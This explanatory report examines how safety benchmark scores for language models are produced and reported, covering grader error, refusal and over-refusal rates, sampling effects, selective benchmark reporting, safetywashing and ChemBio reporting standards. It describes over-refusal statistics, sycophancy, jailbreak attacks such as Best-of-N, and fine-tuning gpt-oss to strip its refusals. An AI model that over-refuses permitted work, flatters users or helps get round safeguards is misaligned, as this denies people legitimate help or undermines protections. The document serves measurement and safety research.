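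Safety documentation had large gaps even under the more generous scoring system. Across the 50 models, developers could earn 200 points for reporting on each topic. They lost 148 on deceptive behaviour, 124 on hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and 116 on child safety.

### DeepSeek-R1 and evidence that arrives late

DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and described it in a preprint. A peer-reviewed version with added safety evidence appeared in *Nature* that September. Anyone grading R1's documentation has to decide which version to assess.

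Wan and colleagues gathered their information on DeepSeek in May and June 2025, before the *Nature* version came out. The evidence in that version could not have earned the point for risk testing anyway, because that indicator requires a company to publish its results at release. DeepSeek's 20% score on risks therefore fairly reflects what users had at release, but not everything DeepSeek eventually published.

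When a document had several versions, including a peer-reviewed one, Reuel and colleagues instead graded the latest they could find. They searched for sources between July and October 2025, so their grade for R1 could reflect either version, depending on when they looked. DeepSeek's five releases averaged 1.0 for bias and 1.2 for sensitive content.

Developers publish evidence after release often enough to affect these measurements. About 13% of the first-party grades in the revised study came from this later material, which was usually more detailed than what came with the model. OpenAI, for example, published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing it.

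Both rules are reasonable. Grading the latest version of the documentation shows what someone choosing a model today can learn about it, while grading the release version shows which claims the developer was prepared to support with evidence at release. The release version matters particularly for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall the copies. People had been downloading, altering and redistributing R1 for eight months before the *Nature* paper appeared, so any problem the paper revealed would already have been present in their copies.

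## How a safety benchmark score is produced

If a developer reported "3% harmful responses" for a new model, that statement would probably score a 2 on the scale that Reuel and colleagues used. Using different prompts or a different grader can change such a figure severalfold, so a reader who doesn't know the method can learn little from the number.

### From prompts to a percentage

Producing the figure takes five steps.

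1. The developer chooses the prompts. A safety benchmark often has a few hundred, such as the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a widely used set.
2. The developer sets the conditions. These include the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message, and the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At a temperature of 0 the model always picks the likeliest next word.
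3. The developer runs the model and saves its answers, often just one for each prompt.
4. A grader marks each answer as harmful or harmless. The grader can be a person, a program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help", or a model grader, which is a language model that scores another model's answers.
5. The developer divides the number of harmful answers by the total, and may then average the results across several kinds of harm.

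The choice of prompts alone can decide the result. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on two of its own prompt sets. On the older set, its grader found no unsafe answers to requests about non-violent crime. On the newer, harder set, which has longer and more realistic conversations, it marked about 31% of the answers unsafe. OpenAI could truthfully have reported either score, but it published both and explained that the older set had become too easy to show further progress.

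An average score can hide a weakness in one kind of harm. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* reports that attacks on Gemma 4 succeeded 12.3% of the time overall, but the rate was 52.8% for misinformation and at or near zero for four other kinds of harm.

### Refusal, attack success and over-refusal

Besides the share of harmful answers, developers and researchers often report one of three rates:

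refusal rate = harmful requests declined ÷ harmful requests made

attack success rate = attempts that get forbidden content ÷ attempts made

over-refusal rate = harmless requests declined ÷ harmless requests made

A high refusal rate can be misleading, because a model that declines everything scores 100%. The rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) gave 75 biology prompts to Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, which refused none of them outright. On the 22 prompts closest to hazardous work, it hedged every time, holding back while still engaging with part of the request. A grader that only distinguished "complied" from "did not comply" would have put all 22 responses in the second category and recorded a perfect score on those prompts.

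A broken model also fails to comply. For this reason, *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) counted incoherent output separately from genuine refusals.

Some answers that aren't refusals are still harmless. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) compressed eight small models. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that refusals fell by 3.6 percentage points on average and harmful answers rose by 2.6.

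A model can also score low for harm because it is too weak to give useful instructions. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests about US crimes, checks for this in the small model Gemma-2B. The model refused between 62.9% and 92.4% of requests, depending on the attack, and gave detailed answers when an attack worked. Its low harm score therefore came mainly from refusals.

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt has a probability q of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts works is:

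1 − (1 − q)^k

When q is 1%, an attacker who tries once succeeds 1% of the time, and one who tries 100 times against the same model succeeds at least once 63% of the time.

The over-refusal rate is a useful check on the other two rates, but it should be read alongside them, because a model that answers everything, including requests for weapons, has an over-refusal rate of zero. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful instructions and a paired set of harmless ones. The models declined 11.9% of the harmless instructions on average, and those with fewer violations did not decline noticeably more of them. This is decent evidence that the safer models were not refusing everything.

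### How much of a difference is chance

Return to the claim that "Model B is safer than Model A". Suppose that Model A gives 12 harmful answers to 200 prompts and Model B gives 6. The rates are 6% and 3%, so a developer could announce that it had halved harmful responses. The usual approximate 95% interval for the difference is:

(pA − pB) ± 1.96 × √[pA(1 − pA)/200 + pB(1 − pB)/200]

The difference here is 3 ± 4.1 percentage points, or about −1 to +7, so Model B could be much safer than Model A or slightly less safe. If the rates stayed the same, the developer would need about 370 prompts per model for the interval to exclude zero.

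That calculation treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. If both models answered the same 200 prompts, it also matters which prompts they failed. Suppose Model B failed 6 of the 12 prompts that Model A failed, and no others. The results then differ on six prompts, all in Model B's favour. If the models were equally safe, six differences would all favour the same model only about 3% of the time (by an exact McNemar test, which counts only the prompts where the results differ). If the models failed entirely different prompts, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would occur about 24% of the time. Each model's overall score is the same in both cases, so it helps if developers publish the result for each prompt.

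Interpreting a score of zero also requires the sample size. Zero harmful answers in 30 prompts is compatible with a true rate near 10%, because a model with a true rate of 9.5% has a 5% chance of giving none. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper confidence limit after zero harmful answers in n prompts is about 3 ÷ n, so 300 prompts with no harmful answers would lower it to about 1%.

These intervals account only for random sampling error. They do not show whether the prompts resemble what people will ask. Most researchers leave them out. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 papers on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

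### What grader errors do to the score

Graders make two kinds of mistake. They miss harmful answers, and they flag harmless ones. The rate that a developer observes is therefore:

observed = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Here p is the true rate of harmful answers, s is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and f is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. Suppose Models A and B have true rates of 6% and 3%, and the grader has s = 0.9 and f = 0.03.

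| | True rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| Model B | 3% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 5.6% |

Model A gives harmful answers twice as often as Model B, but the ratio of their measured rates is only about 1.5. The grader flags 90% of harmful answers and 3% of harmless ones. Because nearly all of the answers are harmless, more than half of those flagged for Model B are false alarms. With this grader, the measured rate is too high when the true rate is below about 23% and too low when it is above that.

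Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing the formula, a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s for imperfect medical tests:

p = (observed − f) ÷ (s − f)

For Model A this is (0.082 − 0.03) ÷ 0.87, which recovers the 6%. To use this formula, the developer needs to estimate s and f, which requires people to grade some of the answers too. A small sample leaves these estimates too uncertain. If the grader wrongly flags 3 of 100 harmless answers, the true value of f could be anywhere from about 1% to 8.5%. The observed rates for both models fall inside that range, so false alarms could account for nearly everything the grader flagged. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their intervals. In one of their examples, narrowing the interval to 10 percentage points takes about 200 human-graded answers.

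*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compares a model grader with human graders. The human graders made 5,000 decisions, each about one answer and one kind of harm, and found harm in 146 (2.9%). The model grader caught 70 of the 146 and wrongly flagged 233 others, which gave a measured harm rate of 6.1%. It was right about 94% of the time, but that rate was about twice the true one. Most of the false positives came from alarming words in harmless text, and most of the misses were harmful answers framed as educational.

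The formula assumes the grader has the same error rates on both models. If it doesn't, the comparison can be wrong in either direction. Suppose both models have a true rate of 3%, but the grader wrongly flags 3% of Model A's harmless answers and only 1% of Model B's, perhaps because Model B writes more politely. The observed rates are then 5.6% and 3.7%, so Model B appears to give about a third fewer harmful answers even though the true rates are equal. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against applying one estimate of grader error to several models without justification.

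### How often graders are wrong

Keyword graders have the most obvious faults. Abbas and colleagues started with a common design, a program that searches the first 200 characters of each answer for any of 30 refusal phrases. It found only 33% of the refusals that people identified. It missed some because one family of models wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe that the list did not include, and others because the refusal came after a long preamble. Fixing both faults raised the figure to 80%. The researchers had deliberately oversampled answers with these two problems, and among the other answers the original program found 60% of refusals.

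Abbas and colleagues also tested two model graders against the human labels. WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters, identified 81.5% of the harmful answers, and 78.6% of the answers it flagged were harmful. For the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, the figures were 55.6% and 50.0%. These estimates are rough because they rest on 86 answers. The two human annotators did not agree very well either. Before they settled their differences, their agreement on a four-way scale was 0.38, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

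Graders seem much better at recognising refusals than harm. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, two model graders gave the same verdict on refusal 96.2% of the time, but their agreement on harm was only 0.15 on a chance-corrected scale. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) similarly found that model graders reliably separated refusals from unsafe answers but tended to overrate answers in which a model promised instructions but gave none.

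How well graders perform also depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared graders on six safety criteria and found them better at spotting explicit content such as violence than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. The researchers had no human labels for comparison and measured only whether graders agreed with themselves and each other.

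*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four widely used graders against 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models under attack. The graders' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from chance. It also varied by model, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. On undisguised harmful requests, one grader correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

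This result applies to difficult cases and does not show that graders are right only half the time on an ordinary benchmark. The researchers asked people to label only answers that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful, which removed nearly all the easy refusals. For the accuracy tests, they then balanced the sample between harmful and harmless answers. The difficult cases matter most when a developer reports how well a model resists attack.

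The same study shows how false alarms build up over repeated attempts. Best-of-N, an attack that can send up to 10,000 altered versions of a request, stops when a grader flags an answer. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attacker who collects 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one false "success". In one comparison, Best-of-N ranked as the most successful attack before the researchers corrected for false alarms and as the least successful afterward. Adding more graders did not solve the problem, because sometimes they all gave the same wrong verdict.

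Some of the disagreement is about what "harmful" means. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. *HarmMetric Eval* treats useless answers as less harmful. A developer can change a model's score by switching between these definitions. Software faults can also change the score. In *BioRefusalAudit*, a bug caused the grader to label 29 of the 75 answers as refusals when none of them were.

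### Wording, language, sampling and compression

Even with a perfect grader, the score depends on how the developer ran the test. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Gemma 4 31B answered 340 of 647 harmful requests when they were worded most softly and 12 when they were worded most bluntly. A benchmark of blunt requests would therefore make the model look far safer than a benchmark of soft ones.

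The effect of language is harder to assess because developers often don't report safety scores for each language. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b's general knowledge in 14 languages, and at the highest reasoning setting its accuracy ranged from 62.4% in Yoruba to 85.9% in Spanish. The model's safety tables don't break down results by language, so a reader can't tell whether it also refuses fewer harmful requests in Yoruba.

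*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested how sampling affects safety verdicts. It ran 876 harmful prompts through four open-weight models 20 times each, once for every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with a changed verdict rose from 5.1% at a temperature of 0 to 23.6% at a temperature of 1. Verdicts were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text.

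These changes affect individual prompts more than averages, since some answers become safer and others less safe. Across the four models, full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at a temperature of 1, though Larsen suspects that some of those answers were incoherent. Some of the instability also came from the graders. When Larsen switched from one model grader to another, the share of Llama prompts with a changed verdict fell from 32% to 27.3%. A test with one answer per prompt can therefore miss a request that the model complies with one time in ten.

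Many people run open-weight models in compressed form, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Abbas and colleagues tested eight small models, all with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Compression to 4 bits significantly reduced refusals in four of them, by up to 18.5 points, and significantly increased refusals in none. At 8 bits, only one model changed significantly, and it refused more. Other researchers have found 4-bit compression close to harmless for most models, but a developer's score for the uncompressed model is still weak evidence about a compressed copy.

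Compressing the prompt can affect refusal rates more than compressing the model. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) tested systems that condense a long input before it reaches the main model. Llama 3.1 8B refused 96% of harmful prompts when they were uncompressed and 37% after one kind of compression.

### What model cards print beside the score

The table below shows whether three open-weight releases give the details a reader would need. The OLMo 2 column uses a summary card from *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), compiled from the developer's scattered documentation as an example of better reporting. Gemma 4, which has no score, is included for comparison.

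| Detail | gpt-oss-120b | OLMo 2 7B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | By kind of harm | One average, 80.6 | None |
| Test set | In-house, described | Named, six datasets | Not named |
| Number of prompts | No | No | No |
| Grader | Unnamed language models | No | "Automated" and "human" |
| Grader's error rate | No | No | No |
| Test settings | "Default" only | No worked examples in the prompt | Filters off |
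| Interval | No | No | No |
| Over-refusal score | No | No | "Low", no figure |

OpenAI supplies the most information, but it doesn't give the number of conversations, so readers outside the company can't tell which score differences are real. Smaller differences require more conversations to establish. On violent crime in the harder test set, gpt-oss-120b scored 2.8 points below o4-mini. If OpenAI tested the models on separate conversations, it would need about 1,400 for each before the confidence interval for that difference excluded zero. For threatening harassment, where gpt-oss-120b led by 13.7 points, about 70 for each would be enough.

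On the older test set, the scores for non-violent crime were 1.000, 0.991 and 0.983, which would fit zero, one and two failures on about 116 prompts, though larger sets would fit too. If there were 116 prompts, a score of 1.000 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.6%.

OpenAI gave more detail about other tests on the same models. For general capabilities, it says it used the default system prompt and the highest reasoning setting. For long questions about biological threats, it names the model grader and says it checked the grader's agreement with a biosecurity expert, though it gives no agreement rate. OpenAI could have given the same details for its refusal scores.

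The OLMo 2 score is harder to interpret. Dhar and colleagues put "N.A." where the metric should be, so a reader can't tell what 80.6 is a percentage of. The score is also an average over six datasets, so a later model could raise it while getting worse on two of them. The format Dhar and colleagues propose would include the metric, but it has no fields for sample size, grader error or uncertainty.

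Google DeepMind recommends a temperature of 1.0 for all uses of Gemma 4 but does not say what temperature it used in its safety tests. In Larsen's study, verdicts on the earlier Gemma 3 12B changed most often at 1.0.

Google gives more detail for ShieldGemma 2, its image filter. According to the model card, the internal test set had about 500 examples for each of three policies, and the share that broke the policy was 39% for sexual content, 67% for dangerous content and 32% for violence. A filter is itself a grader, and these shares affect how many of its flags are correct. If a filter catches 90% of sexual images and wrongly flags 3% of others, about 95% of its flags will be correct on a test set where 39% of the images are sexual, but only about 23% will be correct on a website where 1% are.

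## Which benchmarks developers choose and how they report the choice

Developers choose which safety tests to use and are free to report none. Popular open-weight models usually come with results on well-known tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge, but seldom on well-known tests of safety. When a developer does publish safety results, readers usually can't tell whether it ran other tests that it didn't report.

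### What recent releases report

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, shows which of 18 benchmarks the developers of seven leading models reported. Nine of the benchmarks measure capability, and nine cover safety and responsible use.

| Model | Weights | Capability benchmarks reported, of 9 | Safety benchmarks reported, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
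| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | Open | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | Closed | 8 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | Closed | 0 | 0 |

Both open-weight and closed developers reported few of the possible safety results. The three open-weight developers reported 12 of 27 capability results and 1 of 27 safety results. The four closed developers reported 24 of 36 capability results and 4 of 36 safety results, and three of those four safety results were for Claude Opus 4.5.

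A developer with an empty cell may still have run safety tests. Stanford HAI notes that the labs test internally but rarely publish results on benchmarks that outsiders can compare. The nine benchmarks also measure different things. HarmBench and StrongREJECT test how models respond to harmful requests, which is what most people would expect of a safety benchmark. SimpleQA tests factual accuracy, and WMDP tests for knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

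The largest count covers Chinese developers, who make many of the most popular open-weight models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies, including the makers of Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to 31 specific models. Developers had published these results by launch for only nine models (1.1% of the total). SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models. The remaining 13 had some disclosure but no result for the particular model.

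China Economic Review gives no separate figure for open-weight models. The total may also include many sizes and versions of the same model, so the share of major open releases with a safety result could be higher than 3.6%. Still, the low figure is consistent with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which compares AI companies' safety practices and lists "major gaps in risk-assessment disclosure" at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta and Z.ai, the maker of GLM.

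### Public and private tests

Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on an open-weight model and check the score. If the benchmark is private, they don't have the questions, so they lose much of the advantage of open weights.

Open-weight developers differ in what they let outsiders check. Outsiders can repeat IBM's risk tests on Granite 3.3, while OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b's refusals with in-house prompts. Gemma 4's tests are unnamed, so readers can't tell whether they were public.

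Developers have a good reason to keep some tests private, because a public benchmark's questions can end up in a model's training data. The model may then do well on those questions without doing well on similar ones, a problem researchers call contamination. For example, a developer could train a model to refuse all 520 instructions in AdvBench and learn little about whether it would refuse others. Some benchmark designers respond by replacing the questions regularly. Ulurmak and Kurban give the example of LiveBench, which draws its questions from recent sources. A developer could also publish results on one public test, which outsiders could check, and one private test, which would be harder to train for.

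Developers of some models have few public safety benchmarks to choose from. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 AI experts, who found such benchmarks scarce for multilingual use and for models that handle images or sound as well as text.

Outside testers don't always make up for what developers leave out. CAICT, a Chinese research institute, tested 15 models from three companies in 2025 and has found serious safety risks in Chinese models. But according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT anonymises most of its results, so readers can't match them to specific models.

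### How selection can make a model look safer

Suppose Models A and B are equally safe, and eight independent benchmarks each favour one of them at random. Model B's developer wants to publish three results in which its model wins. There are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns of wins and losses. Model B wins no benchmarks in one pattern, exactly one in 8 patterns and exactly two in 28. The chance that it wins at least three is:

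1 − (1 + 8 + 28) ÷ 256 = 219 ÷ 256 ≈ 86%

If the developer had named three benchmarks in advance, the chance of winning all three would have been 12.5%. The published table would look the same whether the developer chose the benchmarks before or after seeing the results. There is also a 71% chance that each developer can find three benchmarks that favour its own model. Each could then publish an accurate table that seems to show its model is safer.

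This can also work for a less safe model. If Model B has only a 40% chance of winning each benchmark, its developer can still find at least three wins 68% of the time.

Real benchmarks are not independent, because many of them cover the same topics or use the same graders. The more they overlap, the fewer distinct results a developer has to choose from. If all eight were effectively the same test, the chance of finding three wins would fall to 50%. The calculation shows that selecting results this way would be easy and that readers would have trouble noticing, but not how often developers do it.

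Developers of real models can have the same opportunity. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, found that the safeguards of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models it used for comparison. It also found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. Someone could accurately quote either result alone.

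A developer can also choose a test that almost every model passes. HELM Safety combines five public benchmarks, and most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on it. A developer could present a score of 0.95 as a success even though it would be ordinary. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation. New benchmarks were not much better than old ones, with a rate of 42.9% for those less than two years old and 54.5% for those more than five years old.

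Developers also choose the conditions under which they test a model. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, grades models on a five-step scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". Under normal use, most of the models in its jailbreak study scored "Good" or "Very Good". When testers tried to jailbreak them, nearly every score dropped, sometimes by a full grade or more. A developer that published only the normal-use grade would omit the result most relevant to deliberate misuse.

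### Safety scores that mostly measure capability

A model's score on a safety benchmark can also rise simply because the model has become more capable in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains. They investigated which benchmarks make this possible.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and put all the scores on a common scale.
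2. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of those scores that varied most between models. This sum is a model's "capabilities score", and it accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.
3. They scored the same models on each safety benchmark, arranging the scores so that higher always meant safer.
4. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and each safety score. This measures how closely two rankings agree. A value of 100% means that the more capable models were always the safer ones, and −100% means the reverse.

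Model i's capabilities score is (B · PC₁)ᵢ, where B is the table of rescaled scores and PC₁ is the list of weights. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The researchers treated correlations below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
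| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering when the text settles the matter | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes | −37.3% |
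| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability, so a developer could raise them by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. The more capable models did worse on sycophancy and hazardous knowledge.

The two BBQ rows show why naming a benchmark isn't enough. BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so a model that picks someone anyway may be relying on a stereotype. The clear questions, where the text contains the answer, serve as a comparison and mostly test reading comprehension. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on the clear questions as a safety measure.

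The choice of metric can have the same effect. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Ren and colleagues measured it in two ways on the same general-knowledge test. One measure, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy. The other, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5%, because it combines two things:

Brier score = calibration error + a term that shrinks as accuracy rises

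A developer could therefore report a better Brier score for a new model whose confidence was no better matched to its accuracy.

Benchmarks of alignment with human preferences, such as MT-Bench, mostly reward models for being more useful. Alibaba's Qwen team lists "alignment with human preferences" among a model's general capabilities, next to instruction following and tool usage, which seems the right place for it. A statement that a model is "aligned" in this sense is not evidence that it refuses harmful requests.

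### How much the correlations prove

A benchmark can track capability and still measure something that matters for safety. A more knowledgeable model probably repeats fewer misconceptions, which benefits its users whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues accept that a real safety property may improve as models become more capable, but they object to developers claiming safety progress when they have only made a more capable model. Model B could be safer than Model A as measured by TruthfulQA even if the developer did nothing for safety, and it could also know more about biological weapons.

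A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, as the researchers point out. A test that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero.

The low correlations are also less certain than the high ones. With 26 models, the approximate 95% confidence interval for TruthfulQA's 81.2% correlation is 62% to 91%, so the benchmark almost certainly tracks capability. For Discrim-Eval's 33.2%, the interval is −6% to 64%, which includes values well above the researchers' 40% cut-off. The true intervals are probably wider, because some of the models came from the same developers and had a lot in common.

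The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations can change. ANLI, a reading test, was built from questions that the best models of its day got wrong. It may once have measured something distinct from capability, but in this study its correlation with capability was 81.5%. Ren and colleagues recommend that designers of new safety benchmarks publish each benchmark's correlation with capability and that developers recheck it as training methods change.

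Comparing safety methods on a single model holds capability constant. Researchers may already know to use these benchmarks this way, but Ren and colleagues argue that people often ignore such norms once a benchmark becomes popular. Release documents usually compare a new model with an older, less capable one, so they don't hold capability constant.

In their survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban share the concern that scores can improve when the property they are meant to measure does not, but they are more cautious about why, treating saturation, contamination, poorly defined concepts and sensitivity to wording as separate problems that may not have a common cause. They consider benchmark scores useful evidence if readers know the conditions. In the work they reviewed, they found no safety protocol that covered several kinds of risk and that developers applied consistently to leading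 models. They recommend reporting capability, resistance to misuse and openness about governance separately instead of combining them into one safety score.

### Chemical and biological tests

Tests for help with chemical and biological weapons are among the most important in a release document, and developers have the strongest reasons to keep their details secret. STREAM is a standard for reporting the benchmarks used in these tests. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

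- how the test relates to a real threat
- how the developer built and scored it
- how the developer got the model to perform at its best
- the results and their uncertainty
- a comparison, usually with human experts
- how the developer interpreted the results

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Two of the criteria, reporting the number of test questions and reporting a measure of uncertainty, would also address problems with ordinary safety scores.

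Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on three closed models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight were met in full by at least one. Individual tests met fewer. The best-documented tests in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, those in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best result for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 5 of 19.

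None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. The most notable omissions were:

- an example question from any of the benchmarks
- full details of elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and number of attempts that the testers used to get the model's best performance
- the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion about the risk

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with the company's earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Readers of the original report could see that the model had improved but not that it had reached expert level.

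The other example is a test on solving problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. The organisation that created the test later ran a harder version, which asks for every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version did not show this increase in a potentially dangerous skill, perhaps because both models had reached the highest score it could usefully measure. The harder version came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI was not avoiding it.

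Reed and colleagues suggest reasons developers might have omitted details, and a way to address each. A sample question could reveal dangerous information, but the developer can remove the most sensitive parts, such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did in an earlier publication. Publishing questions also risks contamination, though one example carries much less risk than the whole test. Elicitation details could help attackers or competitors, so the researchers propose that the developer show everything to an independent third party, which would publicly state whether the testing followed good practice. Developers may also prefer to weigh all the evidence together instead of committing to fixed thresholds, but they could still publish the kinds of results that would worry them and revise the list later.

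These replies are reasonable, although the third-party option requires readers to trust the third party, since they still cannot check the test themselves. Keeping elicitation secret probably protects less with an open-weight model, because an attacker who has the weights can try as many prompts as they like without anyone watching.

The researchers chose these companies because they were among the most open about such tests, so other developers' reports were probably less detailed. The study covered only three reports, all from spring 2025 and none for an open-weight model. The researchers had also helped write the standard, and some of the grading required judgment. To limit errors, two people graded most tests independently, and the researchers asked the companies' safety teams to point out mistakes.

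OpenAI's model card for the open-weight gpt-oss-120b meets at least some of STREAM's reporting criteria, such as naming the model grader for questions on biological threats. A full STREAM assessment of the card would show whether it meets the rest.

### EvalCards as a remedy

Dhar and colleagues propose a short summary of all the tests, whereas STREAM asks for a lot of detail about one kind. Their EvalCard lists the languages and input types the developer tested, followed by separate tables of capability and safety results. Each row gives the ability or risk, the benchmark, the metric and the score. One score should come from a "zero-shot" test, with no worked examples in the prompt, so that readers can compare models under similar conditions.

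Dhar and colleagues propose that the developer write the card at release and update it after each major change to the model. On a hub such as Hugging Face, it would be a separate file, eval.md, next to the model card. The researchers want it there because developers now scatter their results across papers, appendices and blog posts. Even for OLMo 2, whose documentation is unusually open, the researchers often had to look up other papers to find which metric the developer had used.

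The sample card for OLMo 2 has nine rows of capability results and one row for safety. The card lists TruthfulQA under knowledge, which fits what Ren and colleagues found. The format makes an imbalance like this easy to see, and Dhar and colleagues argue that readers benefit from knowing what a developer has not tested.

But an EvalCard would not stop a developer from choosing favourable benchmarks. Dhar and colleagues deliberately leave the choice to developers and ask them to report whatever tests they have run. Readers cannot check that the list is complete, so a developer with eight results could publish only three. STREAM has the same limitation, since its criteria apply only to the tests that appear in a report. To prevent selective reporting, developers would have to name their benchmarks before seeing the results, or use the same set for every release.

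There is also little evidence on how EvalCards would work in practice. Dhar and colleagues made three sample cards themselves, for OLMo 2, a small Qwen3 model and the closed model Gemini Flash 2.0. When they published the proposal in 2025, they had not tested the format with users or on a model hub. They had difficulty finding the information for the cards, which suggests that outsiders can't easily write them, so the idea depends on developers being willing to write them.

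## Testing a model after its safeguards are removed

Benchmark results, even when complete and honest, describe only the model as the developer released it. Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can change its weights first, so a claim about misuse needs a tampering evaluation, which tests the model after such changes. Few developers report one. OpenAI published detailed results for gpt-oss in August 2025. Thinking Machines Lab, a US company, ran a similar study on its Inkling models in 2026 but published only the conclusion. Both argued that their release would add little to the risk from models people could already download.

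### What a refusal score leaves out

Gryphon Free Response, one of OpenAI's biology tests, asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released gpt-oss models scored about 0% on it because they always refused. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, then trained a copy of the larger model to comply and to be as good as possible at biology. The copy scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

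A score on a test like this combines two things:

test score = share of questions answered × share of those answers that are right

Suppose Model A answers 5% of the questions and gets 60% of those right, while Model B answers 80% and gets 10% right. Model A scores 3% and Model B scores 8%, so Model A looks less dangerous. If someone removes the refusals from both and their accuracy stays the same, Model A scores 60% and Model B 10%.

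Refusal scores are still useful for ordinary use, since many people run a model as they find it.

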